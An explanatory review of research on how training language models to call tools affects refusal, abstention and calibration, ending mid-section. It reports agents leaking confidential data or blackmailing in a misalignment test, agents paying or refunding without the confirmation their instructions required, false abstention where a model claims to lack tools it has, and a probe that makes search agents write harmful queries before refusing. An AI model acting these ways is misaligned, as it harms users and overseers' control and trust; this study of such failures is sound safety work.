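# How training language models to call tools affects refusal and honesty

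## Tool-calling training, refusal and honesty: what they are and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and on its own it can only write. Tool calling, or function calling, lets it use outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator, an email account or a company's database. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out, and the result is returned as text for the model to read. A model that repeats this process over many steps towards a goal is called an agent.

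Most models need training to call tools well. Developers usually start with an instruction-tuned model, meaning a chat model that already follows instructions and declines harmful ones, and train it further on examples or rewards for using tools. This training rarely includes anything harmful, yet Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) reported in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that chat models were more likely to carry out harmful tasks after it. Other researchers worry that tool-trained models invent tools and answers, or overstate how sure they are. Whether the training itself causes any of these problems is an empirical question, and the answer depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

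### One tool call, and the training example it makes

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends back the output, and the model either answers or makes another call.

Google's guide to tool calling with its open model Gemma 4 gives a complete example. The application describes a function named `get_current_weather`, which takes a location and, optionally, a unit of temperature. When the user asks what the weather is in Tokyo right now, the model writes a call to `get_current_weather` with the location set to "Tokyo, JP". The application runs the function, which returns a temperature of 15 and the word "sunny", and the model then tells the user that Tokyo is sunny at 15 degrees Celsius. The function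 is a dummy that returns the same weather for every city, so when the user asks about running in Seoul, the model reports 15 degrees and sunshine there too and recommends the run.

To turn a tool-calling exchange into a training example, a developer stores it as one text and marks the parts that the model should learn to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chat models, explains that developers mask the user's words and the tool's output so that the model does not learn to predict them. From the call and the final answer, which are left unmasked, the model learns to call a tool when a request fits it, fill in the arguments from the user's wording, and use the result in its reply. The example does not include a request that the model should refuse.

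### How the training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given outputs. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer, the training computes the probability that the model gave to that token and adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to raise it. The quantity that it minimises is

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

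where x is the prompt, y the example answer and π the model's probability for the next token. The model never tries anything out during SFT. It imitates.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating a given answer. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more probable. In agentic RL, one attempt can include many tool calls, and the reward often arrives only at the end, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, makes behaviour that did better than predicted more probable, and clips each update to limit how far the model changes in one step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no second network. It compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their mean reward from each reward and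 dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success counts for about +1.73 and each failure for about −0.58. This kind of reward matters for honesty because it favours guessing over saying "I don't know". Both "I don't know" and a wrong guess get 0, but a guess is sometimes right. Refusing a harmless task also gets 0.

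Both methods can update every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) uses less by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the width of B) is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

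A network that learns something new can lose something it learned earlier, because the same weights serve both. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is the most obvious reason to suspect that a harmless fine-tune could damage refusal. How much a model forgets seems to depend on the training method. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to follow a route through city streets using compass directions and then had to do it with "left" and "right". RL raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), whose work Lambert also reviews, found that the loss of older skills closely follows how far the model's output probabilities drift from their starting point. RL drifts less because it trains on text that the model was already fairly likely to write. These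 experiments measured skills, so they don't show that agentic RL damages refusal less than SFT does. If refusing never earns a reward, RL could weaken refusal even in a model that forgets little else.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what agent data leave out

The simplest way to teach refusal is to add harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, to the SFT data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making these pairs about 5% of the examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of safety in tool-using agents, trained refusal with LoRA on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, and none of these examples mentioned a tool.

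Companies do something similar but more elaborate. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model built for agent work, NVIDIA gathered unsafe prompts from four public collections, including jailbreaks (prompts that use a trick to get round refusal). It balanced these with safe prompts, presumably to stop the model from refusing everything that sounds alarming. NVIDIA also varied the refusals by subject, so that prompts about self-harm lead to a mention of helplines, and filtered the responses with a safety classifier.

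Tool-use data, by contrast, usually consist of demonstrations of harmless tasks collected under ordinary conditions, as Hahm and colleagues point out. Quality filters can also remove refusals without developers intending it. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used set of 60,000 function-calling examples covering 3,673 functions. Its pipeline keeps an example only if the answer parses as a valid call, the call runs without error, and another language model judges that the result fits the request. A refusal in plain words would fail the first check. NVIDIA's filter for simulated tool-use conversations similarly drops any conversation in which a participant acts against its goal, and the agent's goal is to help the user finish the task.

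One exception is *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some of the tasks are harmful, and refusing is one of the actions the agent can learn.

### Refusing, abstaining and stating confidence

Refusal means declining a request because of the harm it would cause. For example, an agent with an email tool could send a threatening email for a user, but should refuse. Abstention means admitting that one does not know or cannot do something. A shop's customer-service agent with no weather tool should abstain when a user asks for tomorrow's weather. If an agent searches the web, finds sources that disagree, and gives an answer but says it is only 60% sure, it has neither refused nor abstained. The only issue is whether 60% is the right level of confidence.

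"I'm sorry, I can't do that" can express either a refusal or an abstention, so a scorer that only looks for such phrases will credit a model with good behaviour when it merely lacked a tool. Training can also change one of these behaviours without changing the others. For example, a model might keep refusing to write malware but stop admitting that it has no weather tool.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a test for this second habit. It distinguishes four behaviours: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, saying that the available tools can't answer the question, and answering directly. Every question requires a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. They also observe that public training sets contain many examples of calling an available tool and far fewer of not calling one. *Hammer* (2024), a project on small function-calling models,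 addressed this gap by adding 7,500 examples in which the right function is missing and the correct output is an empty list.

### The measures

**Refusal rate** is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. **Attack success rate** (ASR) is the share that it carries out or answers harmfully. The term ASR comes from research on jailbreaks, but papers also use it for harmful requests that involve no trick.

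The ASR and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. On a set of harmful web tasks, Hahm and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any agent training, completed 14% and refused 3%. It neither refused nor finished the remaining 83% or so. A weak agent can be safe only because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks. If fine-tuning only makes the model more competent, the ASR will rise with no loss of refusal, so a rise in ASR alone is weak evidence that the model has become more willing.

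Refusal rate is a closer measure of willingness, provided that the test offers tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests the models refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. A refusal rate from a chat test therefore cannot replace one from an agent test, and scorers have to check the model's actions as well as its text.

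**Over-refusal** is declining harmless requests, usually those that resemble harmful ones. Lambert's example is an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Researchers need this measure alongside the refusal rate because a model that declines everything scores 100% on harmful requests.

Ross and colleagues define **tool hallucination rate** narrowly, as how often the model chooses a tool call on questions that come with no tools. In the wider sense, tool hallucination also includes claiming to have used a tool that does not exist and using a tool that cannot do the job.

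**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure it by having agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence (ten in their study) and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

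If a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and six are right, all ten fall into one bin and the ECE is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.30. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% every time, the ECE would be 0, but the Brier score would still be 0.24, because a constant 60% does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score gets close to zero only if confidence is high on the six right answers and low on the four wrong ones.

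In studies of tool use, expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because the model gets more answers right. If a search tool raises the model's score from six right answers out of ten to eight, and the model still states 90% confidence, its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.10 although the way it judges its own answers has not changed. Xuan and colleagues therefore also report the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in every condition they compared.

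### The test sets

Five test sets recur in this research.

- AgentHarm sets malicious tasks that take several tool calls, with simulated tools, and scores both refusal and how much of the task the agent completes.
- RedCode-Exec asks agents to run risky code, such as commands that delete critical system files, and checks whether they do.
- HarmBench is a broad collection of harmful requests, originally for comparing jailbreaks, and mostly tests what a model writes.
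- XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that really are unsafe, so it can measure over-refusal and refusal together.
- The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Its "irrelevance" questions offer only unsuitable tools and check that the model makes no call, but not what it does instead.

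### The comparison that would answer the question

Comparing a specialised product such as Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* with a general chat model cannot show whether training on harmless tool-use data makes a model refuse less, make things up more often, or misstate how sure it is, because two released models may differ in many other ways. Giving tools to a model without training it does not answer the question either, because it tests only the effect of the tools.

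The comparison has to start from one instruction-tuned model and measure it before and after. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of how the last stretch of pretraining affects later behaviour, defines the refusal lost on a test as the rate before a training stage minus the rate after it, and then subtracts the loss in one version of a model from the loss in another. The same arithmetic suits tool training:

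$$\text{effect of tool data} = (R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after tools}}) - (R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after control}})$$

R is the refusal rate, and the control is a copy of the same model that gets the same amount of training on harmless data without tools. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 90% and falls to 60% after tool training, but to 70% in a control trained on cooking questions. Any fine-tuning of that size would have caused 20 points of the 30-point drop, so only the other 10 are due to the tools.

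*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) included a control of this kind, a model trained only on examples without tools, to check whether its gains came from tool use or from more data. However, it measured accuracy, not safety. To study confidence, Xuan and colleagues compared one model when it answered directly, when it was prompted to use tools, and when it was trained by RL to use them. This separates the effect of having tools from the effect of training, but there was no control trained on something else. In their main results on refusal, Hahm and colleagues likewise compared each model before and after training. A drop in such a comparison is real, but any further training might have caused the same drop.

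## Experiments that fine-tune on example agent tasks and test refusal

In August 2025, Hahm and colleagues posted a preprint in which they fine-tuned chat models on harmless agent tasks and tested them on harmful ones before and after the training. A revised version, with some different numbers, appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The revised version covers five models. Attacks succeeded more often against all five after fine-tuning, but the change in refusal varied much more from model to model.

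### Five models before and after

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLM-4-9B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and two closed ones (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash). They made two agents from each open model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one on demonstrations of using websites and the other on CodeActInstruct, a collection of examples in which an agent solves problems by writing and running code. They fine-tuned the closed models on the coding data only.

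Each kind of agent attempted one set of harmless tasks and one set of harmful tasks. The web agents' harmless tasks were ordinary errands from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic shopping, forum and map websites. Their harmful tasks came from WebDojo, which Hahm and colleagues built from seven mock websites. One task is to buy cocaine from an online shop. Most of the WebDojo tasks take only two or three steps, and a program checks the resulting page to see whether the agent succeeded. The coding agents' harmless tasks were simulated household chores from MINT-ALFWorld, and their harmful tasks were about 2,000 risky requests from RedCode-Exec. Some of these requests are much milder, such as one for a script that copies a system's list of software sources to another folder.

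The published rates, before and after fine-tuning, are:

| Model and training data | Success on harmless tasks | Attack success rate (ASR) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.6% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
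| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 34 points. Refusal fell by more than 10 points in only four: both Llama agents, the GLM-4 coding agent and Gemini. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell by 3 points, from 40%. On web tasks, GLM-4 refused as often as before (the preprint reported a slight rise), and Qwen2.5 refused more often even though it also completed more harmful tasks.

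Most of these models also refused few harmful requests before any agent training, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama on web tasks refused more than a fifth. The instructions may partly explain this, because the standard prompt for the web agents included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand". Fine-tuning on web tasks might also have taught models to follow such a prompt more closely, in which case Llama refused less on web tasks partly because it was better at following an instruction that discourages refusing.

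### Lost refusal or gained skill?

A model completes a harmful task only if it doesn't refuse and then manages to do it. The ASR is therefore a product:

$$\text{ASR} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{completion rate when not refusing}$$

The published percentages for Llama on web tasks correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 73. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused 19 tasks, attempted 54 and completed 24, or 44% of its attempts. After fine-tuning, it refused 5, attempted 68 and completed 47, or 69% of its attempts.

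If Llama had become more willing to attempt the tasks but no more skilled, it would have attempted 14 more and completed 44% of them, or about 6. It actually completed 23 more. Lost refusal alone thus explains about 8.5 points of the 31.5-point rise in ASR. In the preprint, ASR rose from 23.8% to 61.9% and refusal fell from 31.8% to 7.9%, and lost refusal similarly explains about 8 of the 38 points.

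The order of the calculation affects the result slightly. If the 14 extra attempts succeed at the new success rate of 69%, lost refusal explains 13.3 points instead of 8.5. The table below gives both values for every comparison, calculated from the published rates.

| Model and training data | Completion rate when not refusing | Rise in ASR (points) | Part due to lost refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
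| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 44% → 69% | 31.5 | 8.5 to 13.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 21% → 57% | 34.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 51% → 68% | 11.0 | −4.2 to −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51% → 68% | 22.7 | 6.4 to 8.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 73% → 73% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 62% → 89% | 27.7 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 50% → 67% | 11.9 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 63% → 80% | 27.6 | 10.5 to 13.4 |

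Fewer refusals account for most of the rise only for GLM-4 on code. In the other seven comparisons, the rise came mainly from the fine-tuned agents getting further with the tasks they attempted.

This split assumes that a model would have completed the tasks it refused about as often as the ones it attempted. Calling the remainder "skill" also assumes that a model that neither refuses nor finishes was unable to finish. But a reluctant model might stall or do half the job without using any of the phrases that the scorer counts as refusal. If fine-tuning removed that reluctance, the calculation would count the change as gained skill.

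The harmless tests give some reason for doubt. Llama's success rate on harmless coding tasks did not change, but its completion rate on the risky code it attempted rose from 51% to 68%. GLM-4 became far better at the harmless tasks but no better at the risky ones. Household chores may be a poor measure of the ability to run a dangerous script.

A better check is to pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same tools, as AgentHarm does. It also reports a model's average score on the tasks it didn't refuse. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on AgentHarm. Qwen2.5-7B, with no further training, scored 52.4% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 53.4% on the harmless ones. Ministral-8B, which refused nothing, scored 67.4% and 69.1%. These small models seem to fail at harmful tasks for the same reasons they fail at harmless ones, which supports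 the view that they lack skill rather than hide reluctance. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86% of the harmful tasks and scored 71.2% on the rest, compared with 81.0% on the harmless tasks it accepted, so hidden reluctance may matter more in models that refuse a lot.

WebDojo has 70 harmless tasks modelled on its harmful ones, but the tables comparing results before and after fine-tuning cover only the harmful tasks. The same comparison of completion rates on the harmless tasks would show how much of the rise on web tasks came from greater skill.

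### Conflicting figures for the same model

The published paper gives two different sets of results for the fine-tuned Llama agents. In the main comparison, the web agent has an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.4% and a refusal rate of 6.9%. A later table tests the effect of starting every answer with "I can't". Without that opening, the same agent has an ASR of 76.2% and a refusal rate of 0%. The coding agent's success rate on harmless tasks is 71.8% in the main comparison and 84.3% in the later table. The rise in Llama's ASR on web tasks also differs, at 38.09 points in the introduction and 31.5 in the main table.

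Some of these numbers appear to be left over from the preprint. Both 76.2% and 38.09 points correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 63, the size of the preprint's harmful web test, while the figures in the new main table fit a test of 73 tasks. The change in the test can't fully explain the mismatch, because the preprint already gave both 61.9% and 76.2% for the fine-tuned Llama. The figure for Qwen2.5 before fine-tuning changed even more, from 14% of harmful web tasks completed in the preprint to 49% in the published table.

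Llama's rise holds up despite all this, since it is more than 30 points in either version. Qwen2.5's rise on web tasks seems less certain, because at 11 points it is smaller than the gap between the two figures for the fine-tuned Llama. Qwen2.5's refusals also increased from 2 tasks to 8, which could be chance.

### Agents that leak information without being told to

Hahm and colleagues tested whether an agent obeys a harmful request. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) studied harm that an agent does on its own initiative, and compared several kinds of training data. Dixit used LoRA to train copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 tool-use examples each. The examples Dixit generated are sequences of tool calls and results without written reasoning.

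In the adversarial set, the agent completes its task partly by interfering with others. In one example, its task is to analyse students' work, but it finds that an unrelated program is using a lot of processing power and lowers that program's priority. Dixit then had Gemini 2.5 Flash delete the harmful steps to make a filtered set. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote another set from the same tasks and instructions, and these two sets were harmless from the start.

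The last set came from ToolACE, a public collection that developers often use to train function calling. *HyFunc* (2026), a study of faster function calling, describes ToolACE's automatic pipeline, in which language-model agents generate the dialogues and two layers of checks verify them. Dixit sampled enough of ToolACE to match the other sets' token counts.

The main test was Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite, which puts a model in a fictional setting where it could leak confidential information or blackmail someone. Dixit ran each trained model 1,000 times on the leaking scenario.

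| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless tasks written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Adversarial tasks with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Adversarial tasks | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that removing individual actions failed because the intent behind the adversarial data was spread through the whole example, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of calls. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found something similar when they trained a student agent on examples produced by a teacher agent. If the teacher had an unsafe habit, such as changing file permissions as its first resort, the student picked it up even when the examples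 looked safe and the researchers had removed the telltale words. They used a teacher trained on random tasks as a neutral comparison.

The ToolACE result is the most relevant to a developer with ordinary, harmless data, and it shows a small increase, from 46 leaks in 1,000 runs for the starting model to 73 in 1,000 after fine-tuning. Recalculating from these counts gives the starting model a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 6.1%, which slightly overlaps the ToolACE interval of 5.8% to 9.1%, although Dixit reports no overlap. A direct test of the difference still gives a p-value of about 0.01. The intervals for the Claude and Gemini sets are also close, with one ending at 13.1% and the other beginning at 13.2%.

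These intervals reflect only the random variation between repeated runs of one prompt. Dixit acknowledges that wording the scenario differently could change the rates, and that all the results come from a single model. Blackmail was too rare to say much about. Its rate was 0.6% for the starting model, 0.3% after ToolACE and at most 2.6% in any group.

Scores on four broad tests, covering dangerous knowledge, toxic language, gender bias and common misconceptions, worsened by similar amounts whatever the training data, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the decline. General knowledge held up. Leaking, by contrast, varied more than threefold between the training sets, so it must depend on what is in them. Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals against the developer's wishes) found none in any model, but each test used only 100 runs, and zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of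 3%.

Leaking is an action, so training an agent to act more readily may increase leaks even if it doesn't weaken the agent's tendency to protect confidential information. Dixit's experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Like the comparison by Hahm and colleagues, it also has no control group trained on harmless text without tools, so the rise in leaks after fine-tuning on ToolACE may have nothing to do with tool use.

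### Tool data that make a model decline more

Training on tool data can also make a model more likely to decline. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples. Roughly 6,000 were their own office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and sending email, and the rest came from three public collections, including ToolACE.

The resulting model did its office tasks almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the standard questions in BFCL, the function-calling test, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. On 400 simple questions that each needed one call, it made no call in 374, and in 255 of those it claimed not to have access to the tool it had just been given. Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to stock phrases in the public data, such as "I don't have access to tools that...", which appeared in about 780 examples from one collection released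 by NVIDIA. After they removed such examples and limited the number that open without a call, accuracy recovered to 84.8%.

This is false abstention, because the model turns down harmless requests by claiming to lack an ability it has. A scorer that looks for stock phrases would wrongly count it as refusal.

But the same training made the model less cautious about irreversible actions when it used unfamiliar tools. The system prompt tells the agent to ask for confirmation before any action that can't be undone, and the office examples demonstrate this. The model learned to ask every time with the office tools, but Kovalenko and Redchych then gave it an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Before training, Qwen3-4B had paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks. After training, it did so 37 times, or 24 when trained on the cleaned data. When the task was to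 buy something, the fine-tuned versions paid without asking in roughly half to two-thirds of cases.

Gained skill can't easily explain that result, because Qwen3-4B succeeded in 75% of the buying tasks before training and only between 21% and 39% afterwards. It is a better explanation for three other models in the study, whose unconfirmed actions in the shop rose from 1 to 45 (Qwen3-1.7B), from 2 to 39 (Falcon3-3B) and from 2 to 6 (Phi-4-mini). Before training, Qwen3-1.7B had solved only 13% of the shop tasks and Phi-4-mini had hardly called any tools, so they probably had few chances to take unconfirmed actions.

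None of these requests was harmful, so the experiment measures how careful the model is with irreversible actions, not whether it refuses harmful requests. But it does show that a model can learn to be cautious with the tools in its training data while becoming less cautious with other tools.

### A near-null result, and a rise without tools

*AgentAlign* mainly teaches agents to refuse, but one of its side experiments comes close to testing the effect of harmless tool data. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and harmless tool tasks, including 1,840 examples from ToolACE. With the full mixture, the model's average score on AgentHarm's harmful tasks fell from 41.9% to 6.7%. When they repeated the training with only the harmless tool data, the score was roughly the same as before any training.

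This differs from the large rises that Hahm and colleagues measured. But the score combines willingness with skill, so either could have changed even though the total barely did. Some of the harmless tasks were borderline, such as security testing, and may have taught the model to accept requests that sound dangerous. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal also held up best among the open models that Hahm and colleagues tested, so both studies suggest that the effect varies by model.

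Harmful compliance can also rise after harmless training that involves no tools. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested pairs of models that exchange internal signals instead of text, through a small trainable link. The receiving model carried out 9.0% of harmful requests on its own and 8.5% with an untrained link. After the link was trained only on harmless tasks, the model carried out 31.1%, although its own weights had not changed. It had become much less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Training a link between models differs greatly from fine-tuning a model to call tools, but both reward completing tasks and include no reason to refuse. If that is what weakens refusal, a control group trained on harmless tasks without tools might also refuse much less often.

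## Experiments that train search agents by reinforcement learning and test refusal

Reinforcement learning (RL) can turn a chat model into a search agent by rewarding correct answers to factual questions. This training seems to leave refusal of plain harmful requests almost unchanged. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) scored how firmly models declined such requests, from 0 to 100. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 91.8 before training and 92.5 after. But when the trained model searched before it had a chance to refuse, its queries were more harmful than those of the original model in the same position.

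### How the agents learned to search

In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO. The revised version, which appears on the ICML conference site as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, adds GRPO and two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each combination of model, algorithm and search source (a stored copy of Wikipedia, or Google) had one training run, for a total of 16.

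The training questions were harmless and factual. The reward for each reply depended on its answer and its format:

- A right answer earned 1.0 in the required format and 0.8 otherwise.
- A wrong answer in the required format earned 0.3 if the search results contained the right one, and 0.2 if they didn't.
- A wrong answer in the wrong format earned 0.1, and no answer at all earned 0.

The required format is reasoning, then a search, then an answer, so the model gets some reward for searching even when its answer is wrong. The reward doesn't depend on whether a query is harmful. As is usual with such rewards, answering "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong guess.

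Yang and colleagues tested the models on one-sentence harmful requests from four public collections, using 299 requests in the paper's first version and a larger set in the revised one. Another language model, Prometheus-7B, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how strongly it refused and how harmless its content was, and each search query for harmlessness. The published scores are these ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100. A refusal score of 92.5 is therefore an average strength of refusal, not the percentage of requests the model declined.

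### What the refusal score misses

Yang and colleagues then got the models to search at the start of the reply, before they could refuse. The table compares the models with and without this probe. The scores after RL come from PPO training with the stored copy of Wikipedia, and the ranges cover the two most effective variants of the probe.

| Model and score | No probe, before RL | No probe, after RL | Probe, before RL | Probe, after RL |
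|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal | 91.8 | 92.5 | 75.3 | 71.8 to 76.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, answer safety | 92.5 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 65.4 to 73.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, query safety | – | 72.3 | 37.0 | 22.7 to 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | 96.2 | 97.1 | 79.2 | 74.0 to 79.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, answer safety | 96.9 | 96.2 | 78.1 | 70.9 to 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, query safety | – | 41.3 | 22.5 | 12.6 to 13.5 |

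The largest falls in query safety that Yang and colleagues report are 68.6% for Qwen (from 72.3 to 22.7) and 69.6% for Llama with Google search (from 37.5 to 11.4). Both figures compare a trained model under the probe with the same trained model without it, so they mostly measure the probe's effect. The untrained models also wrote harmful queries under the probe. Compared with those models, the trained ones scored about 8 to 14 points lower on query safety for Qwen and 9 to 10 points lower for Llama.

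That is still a real loss if it holds up, because it removes between a fifth and two-fifths of an already low score. But the scores before and after RL come from separate experiments, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. Refusal under the probe hardly differs between the trained and untrained models. Training seems to have changed what the models search for more than whether they refuse.

The models sent some harmful queries even without a probe. On plain requests, the trained Qwen often refused and then searched for something harmless. For example, when asked for instructions for money laundering, it searched for the consequences. Even so, about 19% of its Wikipedia searches and 23% of its Google searches were harmful. Llama rarely searched after refusing. It sent only 23 queries to Wikipedia across 299 requests, and about 12 of those queries were harmful.

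The 14-billion-parameter Qwen shows the gap most clearly. After GRPO training with Google search, it scored 94.5 for refusal but 22.8 for query safety, again with no probe, so its refusals alone would have shown little wrong. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the 7B model an opening refusal and had it search immediately afterwards. Its refusal score stayed at 92.5, partly because the judged text included the supplied refusal, but its answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9.

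### Why harmless questions might produce harmful queries

For most factual questions, a good search query repeats the main words of the question. Yang and colleagues argue that RL strengthens a model's habit of writing such queries because they tend to find the answer. Given a harmful request, a model with this habit writes a harmful query. An instruction-tuned model usually avoids this because it tends to begin its reply by refusing, before it searches. If it searches first, nothing in the RL training discourages a harmful query, and the results give the model material for a harmful answer.

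To look for this change inside the models, Yang and colleagues recorded a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text, at the point where a search begins. They averaged the activations for harmful queries and for harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

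Here each μ is an average. The further a model's activations lie along d, the more they resemble those that precede a harmful query.

Shifting the untrained Qwen's activations towards the harmless end raised the number of safe queries under the probe from 78 to 158 out of 267. The model often kept the subject but added words such as "legal consequences of". This suggests that the direction has a causal effect on the queries. During GRPO training, activations moved towards the harmful end. By step 200 they lay about 2.5 times as far towards it as in the untrained models, while accuracy on harmless questions rose.

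In Qwen, the most useful version of this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. A model could therefore drift towards harmful queries without becoming much less likely to refuse, which fits the scores on plain requests.

### A penalty on the drift

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty from the reward when activations point towards the harmful end:

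$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0, \hat{h} \cdot d)$$

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the text up to the start of each search. Scaling the resulting activations to length 1 gives ĥ. If ĥ points towards the harmless end, the penalty is zero. The weight λ was 16 in the main experiments.

The training data contained only harmless questions, yet 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side. These queries averaged about 0.04 along the direction, giving a penalty of about 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, which is large compared with the maximum reward of 1. Qwen soon learned to avoid the penalty, and by step 50 fewer than 1% of its queries triggered it. The penalty added 0.3% to the computation in each step and had little effect on accuracy.

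Under the probe, the repaired Qwen scored 39.7 for query safety and the repaired Llama 24.8. The original models scored 37.0 and 22.5 under the same probe, and Yang and colleagues describe the repair as restoring their safety. The repair thus removes the damage from training but leaves the original models' weakness. Llama's refusal score was 74.8 after the repair, below the original model's 79.2.

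To check that the direction mattered, the researchers tried a random one instead, and query safety didn't recover. This is a weak control because none of the 30,016 training queries fell on the positive side of the random direction, so the model never received a penalty. A better control would use an unrelated direction that triggers penalties of similar size. Yang and colleagues also note that they tested the repair only on the probe they had used to find the problem, so it might fail against a probe designed to get round it.

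### The judge and the artificial probe

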